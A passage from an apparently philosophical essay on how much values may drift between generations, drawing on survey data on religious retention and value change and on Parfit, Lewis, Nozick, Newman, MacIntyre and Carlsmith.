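According to Smith and colleagues, 12.6% of American adults grew up without a religion, and 73% of them have stayed that way, so *s* is 0.73. Another 20.2% of all adults grew up with a religion and left it. They make up about 23% of the remaining 87.4% of adults, so *j* is 0.23. The table applies these rates repeatedly, starting from how today's adults were raised.

| Generation | Unaffiliated share of the population | Chance of being unaffiliated, with an unaffiliated ancestor in generation 0 | Chance of being unaffiliated, with a religious ancestor in generation 0 |
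|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (today's adults) | 29.3% | 73.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 41.8% | 52.8% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 43.9% | 49.4% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The unaffiliated share climbs quickly at first and then settles near 46%. The share stops moving when as many people leave the group as join it, which happens at

settled u = j / (1 − s + j)

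Individuals keep switching even when the national share of religious people stays the same, so a poll that measured only that share would show no change. In each generation, more than a quarter of the children from unaffiliated homes take up a religion, and almost a quarter of the children from religious homes leave theirs.

Meanwhile, the link between a person's beliefs and those of any particular ancestor weakens. The gap between the last two columns is 50 points after one generation, 25 after two and about 3 after five. Each generation multiplies it by *s* − *j*, which is 0.5 here. By the fifth generation, knowing what an ancestor believed is almost no help in guessing what a descendant believes, although the population as a whole has barely changed since the fourth.

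The same calculation gives a different result for Catholics. About 30.2% of American adults grew up Catholic and 57% of them still are, while only about 2% of everyone else has joined. The link to an ancestor fades at nearly the same speed, multiplied by 0.55 each generation. But because so few people join, the Catholic share would settle near 5% rather than 46% if immigration did not keep replenishing it. A retention rate is therefore little use for predicting a society's future values without a measure of how many people join.

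The model makes strong assumptions. It holds the rates constant, although the retention of the unaffiliated rose by 20 points in about ten years, and it gives every group the same number of children. It also assumes that grandparents influence children only through the parents. Tamariz and colleagues tested this in 223 of their families and friendship groups. For religion, grandparents' influence on students ran almost entirely through the parents, with path coefficients of 0.54 from grandparent to parent and 0.50 from parent to student, which multiply to 0.27. For environmentalism and health habits, grandparents also had a direct link to students, so a model that passes values only through parents would overstate how fast those values fade.

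### Changing minds or changing people

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. About thirty years later, the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, no longer included the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or the people who held the old view had died and younger people with different views had taken their place, a process called cohort replacement.

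A population's values can change a lot without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people reach adulthood (cohort replacement). Suppose 30% of the oldest adults accept some practice and 70% of the youngest do. If a fifth of the adult population is replaced this way in a decade, acceptance rises by 8 points (a fifth of the 40-point difference) from replacement alone.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of value change on this process. He argued that people care most about whatever was scarce when they were growing up and that their priorities settle by early adulthood. A generation that grew up with hunger or war puts order and economic security first, while one that grew up safe and well fed takes these for granted and cares more about freedom and self-expression. Economic growth therefore changes a country's values with a delay of decades, as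 secure cohorts replace insecure ones. In Inglehart's account, each cohort keeps most of its outlook as it ages, so a gap between young and old needn't close. If young people were liberal only because they were young, they would come to resemble their parents as they got older.

If adults rarely change their values, nearly all of the change comes from new generations replacing older ones. In that process, nobody weighs the old values and then gives them up, because the new generation never held them.

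### Testing whether adults' values settle

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether adults keep changing. They compared two models of how people answer the same question year after year. Under active updating, people adjust their last answer in light of new experience, so a change lasts until something else changes it. Under settled dispositions, people have a fixed tendency from early life, and any departure from it is temporary.

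Three interviews with the same person can distinguish these models. Suppose someone opposes legal abortion after rape in the first interview and supports it in the second. If this was a lasting change of mind, the third answer should match the second. If it was a slip or a passing mood, the third answer is about as likely to match the first. Kiley and Vaisey expressed this as an equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

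Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two. When φ is 0.5, both earlier answers predict the third equally well, as they would if dispositions were settled. The closer φ gets to 1, the more lasting change there has been.

They applied this test to 183 questions about beliefs and behaviour from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014, and most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The abortion question had a φ of 0.62, which indicates more updating than usual. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If dispositions were settled, about 129 of those 257 should have repeated their new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did, a difference of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

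About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and no question showed it in more than 5% of the sample. Lasting change was most common on questions about confidence in the president's administration, confidence in banks, and the chances of finding a good job. These panels spanned a financial crisis and a change of president, so people may have been reporting new circumstances rather than new values. On most of the 22 questions where age made a clear difference, people aged 30 or under made more lasting changes than older people. Exceptions included whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not consider seriously until their own parents are old.

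Vaisey and Kiley (2021) followed this up with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in three panels, which gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars, and have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later. A replication by Silber (2021) found even less updating, but its interviews were only three months apart, which left people little time to change.

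These results support Inglehart's assumption that values settle early, but the tests miss any change that everyone shares equally, because the constant α in the equation absorbs it and φ stays the same. American views of homosexuality, for example, shifted considerably over a few decades, while individuals remained very stable relative to each other. A measure of relative position misses such a shift, just as it misses the uniform fall in religious obedience in the five invented families.

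The panels also lasted only about four years each. The sociologist Philipp Lersch used much longer panels and found lasting change within individuals on most of the measures, though the change was small compared with the stable differences between people. Shorter panels can miss such change. If 1% of adults make a lasting change every two years, a four-year panel will barely detect it, but about 18% of people will change at least once over 40 years of adulthood, assuming that everyone's chance stays the same. Adults do change, but probably too slowly and rarely to account for most of the difference between generations.

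### Countries moving apart

If prosperity changed values in the same direction in every society, there might be a typical human rate of change. The World Values Survey is the best source for checking whether it does. Interviewers carried out the survey more than once in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, with 406,185 people in total. Researchers can calculate each country's average answer to each of 40 questions, then measure how much these averages differ between countries. If the differences grow over time, the countries are moving apart.

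The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on whether euthanasia is, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Most of the growth came in the earlier rounds of the survey, and it has slowed since. On the seven questions that diverged most, most of which concern personal freedom, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

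Between the first and most recent surveys to ask, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The average of the two countries only fell from 35.5% to 33.5%, so using it to measure how much human values changed would miss both shifts.

Inglehart's theory that values change as countries grow richer fits fairly well in Europe, where the richer countries have more distinctive values. The link between wealth and distinctive values is weaker in Asia, so economic growth alone doesn't determine how fast values change. Geography has also become a better predictor of a country's values, as neighbouring countries have grown more alike while values across the world as a whole have grown more varied.

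Because each round of the survey uses a new sample, these figures can't separate the replacement of older generations by younger ones from people changing their minds. The number of years covered also varies by country. The figures are still good evidence against a single rate of change, because a difference in interval can't turn a rise into a fall.

### What kind of baseline this gives

Human values have no single rate of change that could serve as a standard. Even in one country at one time, the share of people who keep their childhood religion ranges from 57% for Catholics to 82% for Hindus. The share also varies with people's age and when they grew up. Of Americans who grew up without a religion, about 80% of those born in the 1990s are still unaffiliated, compared with 60% of those born in the 1950s. The older group has had more time to convert, but its members also grew up when having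 no religion was much less common.

A baseline has to specify the value, the population, the period and the age at which people answered. Each choice can move the result by tens of points, so researchers should make these choices before anyone knows which successors would fall within the baseline. A range also represents past change more accurately than an average. If commitment to free speech fell by 25 points in one generation, and no comparable country had seen a fall of more than 10, there would be good reason to investigate, although the size of the fall would not show that the change was wrong.

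A baseline of this kind can identify unusual changes, but it can't show that ordinary ones are acceptable. Abolition and the spread of Nazi ideology were both large changes, and the rate of change alone can't distinguish them.

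## Whether theories of personal identity supply a cut-off

Surveys can identify unusual changes in values, but setting a limit also requires an account of when a successor still carries on what came before. Philosophers have worked for centuries on the similar problem of how much a person can change and still be the same person. Two of them even gave figures, one a half and the other 137 years. If there were a good argument for either figure, it might also help to set a limit on drift between generations.

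### Connectedness and continuity

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that memory makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objects that, taken literally, this would make it impossible to forget anything one had done. Parfit could not remember putting on a shirt that morning, but he had still put it on. The usual repair is to let a chain of overlapping memories connect a person to their past. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of her schooldays, but she remembers last year, when she remembered the year before, and so on back to her schooldays.

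Memory is only one kind of link. An intention links a person to the later act that carries it out, and a belief, a desire or a trait of character links people to their earlier selves for as long as they keep it. So values count too. Someone who cared about honesty at 20 and still does at 60 has a direct connection across forty years. Parfit builds three definitions from such links:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one.
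- Strong connectedness is the holding of enough direct connections. There are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Continuity is defined by chains of strong connections because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Most adults are strongly connected to themselves yesterday, and were then strongly connected to themselves the day before, but few have nearly as many connections to themselves twenty years ago. Continuity does hold across the whole series. It also has no degrees, because Parfit (1973) defined it so that either every link in the chain is strong enough or the chain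 is broken.

### Why half?

Parfit concedes that nobody can plausibly define "enough" precisely, but says that half the usual connections is enough. This isn't strictly a cut-off, because while someone who keeps 60% of the connections passes, the definition doesn't settle the case of someone who keeps 45%.

The figure comes without an argument. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson repeats the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's complaint that it is hard to see why this number would have any special significance. Gustafsson adds that some threshold might make sense in a theory of identity, since a future person either is you or isn't, but that it makes less sense in a theory of what we have reason to care about, which can allow for degrees.

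The benchmark also depends on what is normal. If most people began to lose their memories and convictions twice as fast, the usual number of daily connections would fall, and so would the benchmark, which is half that number. Nobody has counted the connections, either. "Several thousand" is a guess, and the total depends on whether a person's Catholicism counts as one connection or two hundred, which is the problem of levels of description again.

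Even if someone could do the counting, the rule would allow a great deal of change. Suppose people normally have 1,000 connections to the day before, and one man starts keeping only 500 of his features each day and replacing the rest. He meets the standard every day, so the chain never breaks. If the losses fall evenly on old and new features, he has 250 of the original 1,000 left after two days and about one after ten.

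Parfit also gives a general argument that no better number exists. He imagines a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of the cells in his brain and body with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. After one of the mildest operations, the patient is much like Parfit but enjoys acting. After the most drastic one, the patient is a copy of Garbo, and Parfit no longer exists. It is very hard to believe that somewhere in between, a few extra cells determine whether he lives or dies. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, because someone who knew exactly which features would survive would already know everything there was to know.

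People can still choose to draw a line, just as they might decide that ten grains make a heap. But Parfit thinks such a line would have no rational or moral significance of its own, and that it would be irrational to treat the case just before it as survival and the next as death. This applies to any threshold, including Parfit's own threshold of one half.

### Methuselah and the 137 years

The other figure comes from David Lewis's 1976 essay *Survival and Identity*. Lewis treats a life as a series of person-stages, which are short slices of a person, such as Napoleon during one particular minute. Two stages are "R-related" if they have the right psychological connectedness and continuity. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* quotes Lewis's definition of a person as "a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". Every stage in the aggregate must be R-related to every other, so a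 chain in which each stage is related only to the next is not enough. The aggregate is maximal when no further stage can be added.

The biblical Methuselah lived to 969. In Lewis's version of his life, new memories crowd out old ones, and the opinions and character he had at 90 have almost vanished by 220. People sometimes say that they will be a different person in later life. Lewis considers this an exaggeration for creatures as short-lived as us, but wants it to be literally true of Methuselah after about 150 years. He therefore supposes that two stages of Methuselah are R-related if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart.

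It follows that every stretch of exactly 137 years of Methuselah's life is a person, and that his whole life is not. One person lasts from his birth to the age of 137, and another from 1 to 138. There are 833 of these people if we count only those who begin on a birthday, and infinitely many if they can begin at any moment. Some of them include his stages at both 100 and 200, and others include his stages at both 200 and 300, but none includes his stages at both 100 and 300.

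A visitor on Methuselah's 400th birthday would see one man, although 138 of the 833 people are present. Lewis also arrives at one, because he counts people who share their present stage as one person, and all 138 share a single stage at that moment.

Lewis's cut-off of 137 years is the most precise number in this literature, but it is a device for explaining his theory. He neither has nor claims to have an argument for choosing it over 120 or 150. It is a simplifying assumption, made alongside another, that R-relatedness is all or nothing. The choice still affects the verdicts, since with a cut-off of 120 years, Methuselah at 100 and Methuselah at 230 would no longer be stages of any one person. Later in the essay, Lewis gives up the all-or-nothing assumption and replaces the cut-off with a matter of degree. Identity cannot come in degrees, but Lewis lets personhood do so, which means that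 two stages can belong to the same person to a greater or lesser extent.

### Are direct connections necessary?

Parfit replied in the same volume with *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976). Calling Methuselah "a different person" may mean only that he has changed a lot, as when someone comes back from the war a different person, or it may mean that the earlier man no longer exists and somebody else has taken his place. Parfit thinks the second claim would need a break in the chain, and Methuselah's chain never breaks. So he is the same man from beginning to end, even though he changes almost completely.

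Parfit also complains that Lewis's example of a man who lives to 969 makes the fading of psychological connections look exotic. Even in an ordinary lifespan, a woman of 30 is less strongly connected to herself at 80 than to herself at 31.

Campbell (2001), in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, also rejects Lewis's requirement of connectedness. On the standard psychological theory, a future person can be you, and have what matters to you in survival, without being directly connected to you as you are now. Lewis's alternative puts several people in one body at once. Campbell argues that counting by stages cannot reconcile this with common sense, and that the view leads to further absurdities.

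This objection to Lewis's account of personal identity seems right to me to the extent that 833 overlapping Methuselahs are hard to accept. But a chain can preserve identity and still lose most of what people care about.

Parfit asks us to imagine that, the day after tomorrow, we will remember only what happens tomorrow. Each day we would still remember the day before, so the chain of memories would be unbroken, but we would lose all our memories of our lives up to now. Most people would deeply regret that. They would also regret ceasing to love everyone they now love, however gradually it happened. Parfit concludes that connectedness and continuity both matter, and knows of no argument that one matters more than the other.

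### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), starts from cases in which more than one later thing is a candidate for being the same as an earlier one. A later thing continues an earlier one if its features grow out of the earlier thing's features. To be the same thing, it must also continue the earlier thing more closely than any rival does.

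Nozick introduces the idea with a group rather than a person. In his example, three of the twenty members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers scattered by the Nazis, reach Istanbul and keep meeting. They hear that all the others are dead and conclude that they are now the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine members reached America and have been meeting there all along. The American group is the Circle, and the Istanbul group turns out to be an offshoot, although nothing about its meetings has changed.

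Nozick also requires the closest candidate to be close enough. If a single member of the Vienna Circle had survived and taken up gardening, that person would be the closest thing left to the Circle, but the Circle would no longer exist. How close a candidate must be depends on the kind of thing and on how much weight each of its features deserves, and Nozick gives no general threshold.

Someone choosing among successors still has to set a threshold, because the theory doesn't supply one. Suppose three candidates share 30%, 20% and 10% of their predecessor's values. Under the theory, only the first could be an heir, but whether it is one depends on the threshold. Without a threshold, the candidate that shared the most values would always be approved, however few it shared.

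Another problem is that a lineage can split into rival branches. The founder of a church that later splits might hope that at least one branch stays faithful, or that both do. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, distinguishes the same two wishes in people who are about to divide in two, and argues that the weaker wish, that at least one of them survives, better describes what they want. The weaker wish is easy to satisfy when applied to values, because one faithful village would be enough, however much everyone else changed.

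### From persons to lineages

No theory of personal identity implies that parents and children are the same person. A threshold for being the same person therefore couldn't settle whether children carry on their parents' values, even if philosophers agreed on one. Parfit claims that identity is not what fundamentally matters, and that what does matter comes in degrees. That claim can still apply to changes between generations.

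Applying theories of personal identity to groups is also easier to justify than it seems, because Parfit explains persons by comparing them to nations. Historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England without supposing that one country replaced another. Parfit suggests that we could divide a long life into successive selves in the same way.

One of Parfit's imaginary cases describes a lineage. Eve belongs to a species that reproduces by splitting in two, and each daughter starts life with all of her mother's memories and character. Quinquagesima comes fifty people down the line. An unbroken chain connects her to Eve, but along the way Eve's memories have faded, her ambitions have been replaced by others, and her character has gradually changed. All that Quinquagesima still has in common with Eve is what everyone else has too, such as the ability to speak and swim.

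The links between human generations are weaker than these. Children don't remember their parents' lives, and they get their values through upbringing, example and argument. Gustafsson regards links of this kind as too trivial to justify the special concern we have for our own future. If one philosopher publishes a paper that persuades another, the second now holds beliefs that depend on the first's, but the first has no reason to look forward to the second's experiences as their own. That is a good objection to treating one's children as a form of personal survival, but not to caring whether one's values survive, since a philosopher who wanted those beliefs to spread would have succeeded.

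A simple lineage shows how the two relations differ. Suppose the founders hold ten values, and each later generation drops one of those ten and adopts a new one.

| Generation | Values shared with the generation before | Values shared with the founders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% |
| 6 | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% |

Chain continuity holds throughout because each generation keeps far more than half of the previous one's values. It would still hold if, through such small changes, generation 10 came to despise everything the founders stood for. Chain continuity therefore rules out sudden breaks but sets no limit on total change.

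Direct connectedness does limit the total change. If the cut-off is 50%, generation 5 is the last to carry on the founders' values. At 60% it is generation 4, and at 40% it is generation 6. The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these cut-offs.

Measuring direct connectedness also requires choosing a generation to measure from. In this example, generation 6 shares only 40% of its values with the founders but 50% with generation 1, the founders' children. If half is enough, generation 6 is a legitimate heir of the children but not of the founders. Lewis's definition would give overlapping traditions, running from generation 0 to 5, from 1 to 6, from 2 to 7 and so on, like the overlapping Methuselahs. Anyone who measures from the founders has decided that the founders' values deserve more protection than their children's, and that decision needs its own defence.

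The case of Quinquagesima suggests a further choice about which shared values to count. How much a shared value counts depends on the alternative being considered. Nearly all societies value caring for children, so a generation that still values it has not shown that it carries on its own ancestors' outlook. But if the worry is that something unlike any human society might replace us, caring for children is a distinctive value, and losing it would matter enormously.

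### Concern on a sliding scale

If what matters comes in degrees, it may be a mistake to look for a cut-off. Parfit describes people who care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. They can agree that their old age is as much a part of their lives as next week, and still reply that it isn't irrational to care less about it, because what matters will hold to a lesser degree by then. A founder could take the same attitude to a lineage, and regard generation 2 as very much an heir, generation 5 as partly one, and generation 10 as merely a descendant.

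On this view, nobody has to draw a line between two nearly identical generations and say that generation 5 carries the values on but generation 6 has lost them. Generation 6 is a little further from the founders than generation 5 is, and the founders have slightly less reason to see it as continuing their work.

But the scale measures only one kind of concern. Parfit notes that discounting our own later selves may be morally questionable, because it would leave them disenfranchised. The danger is clearer with descendants, because people in generation 10 can suffer as much as the founders did, and their welfare matters whether or not they share anyone's values. As the generations grow more distant, the founders only have less reason to think of them as carrying something on.

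Parfit thinks it is too crude to say that keeping half the usual psychological connections is about half as good as ordinary survival. Suppose hypnosis removed someone's untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life. The person would be much less connected to their earlier self, but might be delighted. Parfit proposes that the value to me of my relation to a future person depends both on how strongly we are connected and on how good I think that person's features are.

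A single feature can also outweigh many others. In another of Parfit's examples, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The middle-aged man who later asks her to revoke it may have the same memories, manners and taste in music. A simple count of shared features would make him close to the young man, but he has lost the ideals that the young man considered essential to who he was.

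Institutions that must give a yes-or-no answer can still base it on something that varies by degree. Parfit imagines a 90-year-old Nobel Peace laureate who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20, and suggests that the laureate may be so weakly connected to the culprit as to deserve little or no punishment. He offers this as one reason why many countries have statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a set period, often with exceptions for the gravest crimes. The reason for leniency grows gradually, but the law sets a deadline because courts need one. A limit on value drift could similarly set a conventional threshold for a gradual change, as the voting age does.

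The scale handles the historical cases better than a bare threshold does, but only with the help of Parfit's second factor, the worth of the new values, because connectedness alone can't distinguish abolition from the spread of Nazi ideology. However, Parfit's formula assesses that worth from the earlier party's point of view, and many slaveholders of 1750 would have judged abolition a disaster. Getting the right answer about abolition therefore requires a better standard than what the earlier generation thought at the time.

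## Judging change by how it came about

A better standard might be based on how values changed instead of how much. Two people may give up the same belief, one because of a good argument and the other because of a threat. They end up with the same opinion, but only the change caused by the argument seems to carry the old outlook forward. Under this standard, abolition could count as continuity and the spread of Nazi ideology as loss.

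### Why children accept or reject a parent's values

Psychologists usually judge whether parents have passed on their values by how closely the children's answers match their parents'. In *Intergenerational Transmission of Values* (2024), Daniela Barni and colleagues propose value continuity instead, taking "continuity" in its original sense of hanging together. They surveyed 325 pairs of Italian mothers and adolescents and considered the adolescents' motives for accepting or rejecting their parents' values. They concluded that nobody can fully interpret a similarity or a difference without asking whether the child's motives were autonomous.

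A motive is autonomous when someone does something because it seems worthwhile in itself, and controlled when they do it for approval or reward. In *Motivations and contents of parent-child value transmission*, Barni, Donato and colleagues (2017) applied this distinction to parents' motives for passing on values.

Suppose a devout mother has four grown children. Anna goes to church because she believes in God, and Bruno goes because his mother would be upset if he stopped. Carla took the question as seriously as her mother had taught her to and found that she didn't believe, so she left. Dario left because his friends laughed at him. A survey of churchgoing would group Anna with Bruno and Carla with Dario, but Anna's motive is closer to Carla's, since both acted on what they believe about God.

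Some evidence suggests that the difference matters to the children themselves. In *Motivation for agreement with parental values*, Knafo and Assor studied 399 young Israeli adults and 131 adolescents. Agreeing with parents for autonomous reasons was associated with greater well-being, while agreeing under pressure was associated with agitation and guilt. These findings are correlations, and they concern how children feel rather than how long they keep a value. Still, Bruno could plausibly leave the church after his mother's funeral, in which case the similarity between them would have hidden a change that was already likely.

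A child can also share a parent's value without having got it from the parent. Ahn and Reeve (2021) surveyed 233 Korean mothers and their children, aged about 11, over a year. Mothers passed on extrinsic values, such as wealth and fame, directly. Intrinsic values, such as close relationships and personal growth, developed out of the children's own experience of having their psychological needs met. So a mother and her child may both care about friendship, although she never passed the value on. Under a strict rule about how children must acquire values, this would not count as continuity. That seems too strict, since the mother would hardly feel that anything had been lost.

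Autonomous motives can't be the only standard, though. A child can have excellent reasons for rejecting everything a parent stood for, but it would be odd to call that carrying on the parent's values. Carla's case looks like continuity only because she kept her mother's seriousness. Sincerity isn't enough either. Many members of the Hitler Youth believed in the cause for its own sake, and a questionnaire about motives would have put them in the same category as Anna.

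### Newman's seven notes

Carla's case depends on what she kept as well as on why she changed. Theologians have long faced the same problem with doctrines, because a church that claims to preserve an ancient faith has to explain why its teaching has grown. John Henry Newman, who left the Church of England for Rome in 1845, had to answer the charge that Catholics had corrupted the faith of the first Christians. He proposed seven "notes", or signs, of a healthy development in a chapter that appears online as Newman Reader's *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*:

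1. **Preservation of type.** The idea keeps its basic character, as an adult animal keeps the build it was born with. A judge who rules for money has lost the character of the office.
2. **Continuity of principles.** Doctrines may grow, but the principles that direct their growth stay the same.
3. **Power of assimilation.** The idea absorbs material from outside and makes it its own without falling apart.
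4. **Logical sequence.** Later teachings follow from earlier ones, even if nobody worked out the steps at the time.
5. **Anticipation of its future.** Hints of the later form appear early. Early monks mostly did manual labour, but St Pachomius, who wrote the first monastic rule, required a library in every house, so the later scholarship of the Benedictines was no betrayal.
6. **Conservative action upon its past.** The new teaching adds to the old and protects it, and does not contradict or reverse it.
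7. **Chronic vigour.** The idea stays active for a long time, whereas a corruption is energetic but brief.

Newman thinks the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is a corruption, and none of the seven measures size. When Augustus turned the Roman Republic into an empire, he kept the old offices and held them all himself, so a fundamental change looked small. When Diocletian later adopted a crown and a court, the change looked great but altered little. Newman also thinks refusing to change can itself be a corruption. The Sadducees, a Jewish party who held to the letter of the old law, seemed to be its most faithful followers, but he thinks they missed where it was leading.

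The change in the Catholic Church's teaching on slavery is hard to judge by the notes. The Church tolerated slavery for most of its history, and a Commonweal review of a book by the judge and legal historian John Noonan dates its first categorical condemnation to 1965. The change looks like a corruption under the sixth note, because the teaching that slavery is always wrong contradicts the long-standing one that it may be permissible. But it looks like a development under the fourth, because the Church had always taught that slaves were human beings in the image of God, and it takes little further reasoning to conclude that nobody may own them.

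According to First Things' *Development or Reversal?*, Noonan regards many such changes in Catholic teaching as about-faces and thinks that social change helped Christians overcome an earlier moral blindness. One could reply that the condemnation of slavery was a development because the Church reversed only a permission and kept the deeper doctrine of human dignity. But almost any reversal can be called a development if we describe the old teaching broadly enough, just as a survey about music in general would miss the loss of hip hop. Newman himself did not accept that slavery was intrinsically evil.

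The notes also have no weights, so there is no way to settle a case in which they disagree. People who knew the history of Catholic doctrine well have disagreed about how much of it was corrupted, and when. Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption* contrasts the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis, who saw one corruption after another, with the theologians Pusey and Döllinger, who thought the serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century. Newman found no corruption in the Church's doctrines. He reached that conclusion before he set out the notes in his argument, which is a reason to be careful with them, as with any measure chosen after seeing the data.

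A change can also pass Newman's notes and still be terrible by the standards of the people who started it. Newman describes how Luther's followers moved over three centuries from strict doctrine to a religion of the heart, then to rational proofs of the creed, and finally to unbelief. He considers the result heresy or worse, but he calls the process a faithful development because each stage followed naturally from the one before, and Luther himself had already rejected one book of the Bible and insulted another. If Newman is right about the history, Luther's ideas developed faithfully into something that would have horrified him.

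### Traditions that survive a crisis

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre starts from moments when a tradition stops working. By a tradition he means something like a long argument. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) gives his definition as an argument extended through time about authoritative texts and voices. Sometimes the argument gets stuck, because people face a problem that their inherited ideas can't solve, or find that those ideas contradict each other. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he sets three conditions for coming through one with the tradition intact:

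- The new ideas solve the problem that caused the crisis.
- They explain why the old ideas could not solve it.
- They have some fundamental continuity with what the tradition believed before.

MacIntyre goes further than Newman by demanding an explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, people who resolve a crisis need a story that explains both how they could sensibly have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them. Galileo meets this requirement because he worked on the unsolved problems of medieval astronomy and reinterpreted them. MacIntyre thinks Descartes misunderstood his own position when he claimed to throw out everything and start again, because he still relied on the scholastic philosophy he said he had abandoned.

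Christian abolitionists could meet all three conditions. Their view removed the contradiction between equality before God and owning people. They could explain that earlier Christians had missed the contradiction because they had grown up in societies that depended on slave labour and had strong motives not to examine it. And they argued from the same scriptures as their opponents.

Nazi propagandists also offered a solution to a crisis, an explanation of past failure and a claim to continue something old. Germany had lost a war and then suffered inflation and mass unemployment. The Nazis blamed Jews and supposed traitors at home, and presented themselves as restoring an ancient national spirit. Their explanation was false, since Jews had not caused the defeat. MacIntyre can reject it on that ground because he holds that experience can show a whole way of thinking to be mistaken, though he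 admits that this seldom happens and that people can cling to a refuted doctrine for generations. So the conditions separate abolition from Nazism only if the explanation must also be true.

Critics object that each tradition will judge by its own standards whether its explanation succeeds, which would leave no way to choose between traditions. MacIntyre accepts that there is no standpoint outside all traditions but denies that this makes them all equally good, and Seipel defends him in *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015). One argument is that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may then find that a rival tradition solves the problem they could not, and MacIntyre thinks it can be rational for them to switch.

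Such a conversion would be a loss in the sense used here, because the old values would not continue, but it might also be an improvement. A limit that forbade every loss would forbid abandoning a failed tradition. Anyone who writes a limit therefore needs to decide whether it is meant to preserve a tradition or to prevent changes for the worse.

### The Aristotle test

Luther's horror and the slaveholders' objections raise the same difficulty. We want the earlier party's view of a change to count, but not the view they happened to hold before anyone had argued with them. Endorsement on reflection is meant to address this by requiring that the earlier party would accept the change if they were fully informed and had thought about it carefully.

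The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, illustrates this with Aristotle, who believed that some people are slaves by nature. Suppose the ancient Greeks had been able to make later ages keep Greek values, and had done so. On the traditional view, if Aristotle heard the case against slavery, he would understand that nobody is by nature another person's property, and would see that preventing abolition was a mistake by his own standards. Abolition would then carry on something he cared about, perhaps justice or truth, even though it contradicted what he said.

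A later generation's approval of a change in values isn't evidence that the change was good. Carlsmith explains that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, because they judge it by those same values. People today are glad that the Greeks didn't fix our values, but if we accidentally created successors whose only aim was to cause as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't exercised more control, since that would have meant less suffering. Successors may also be grateful for every detail of the past simply because they might never have existed if anything had gone differently.

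A successor's approval of its own values is evidence that they are good only if successors with good values are more likely to approve of their values than successors with bad ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a successor's values are good, and that successors approve of their own values 99% of the time whether those values are good or bad. After learning that this successor approves of its values, we should still think there is a 50% chance that they are good.

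For the same reason, an institution's own description of a change is weak evidence of what kind of change it was. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Development of Catholic Doctrine on Religious Liberty* quotes the Second Vatican Council's stated intention to "develop the doctrine of recent popes" in its declaration on religious freedom. Noonan includes religious freedom among the subjects on which the Church changed its teaching, but the council would probably have used the word "develop" whether or not he is right.

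The Aristotle test does better on the historical cases than any measure of size or speed. Most patriotic German schoolteachers in 1925 would probably have been appalled to learn that over the next twenty years the Nazis would murder six million Jews and ruin Germany. They would likely have been more appalled the longer they thought about it, though some teachers would have approved of the murders. With abolition, information and argument tended to win people over to the change. John Newton, who had commanded slave ships, later campaigned against the slave trade.

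But Newton is only one example, and Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing while continuing to own slaves. We can't question Aristotle, and our confidence about what he would say comes partly from our belief that slavery is wrong. People who thought otherwise would imagine a different conversation. So it is hard for two people with the same evidence to agree on a verdict unless members of the earlier generation are still alive to ask.

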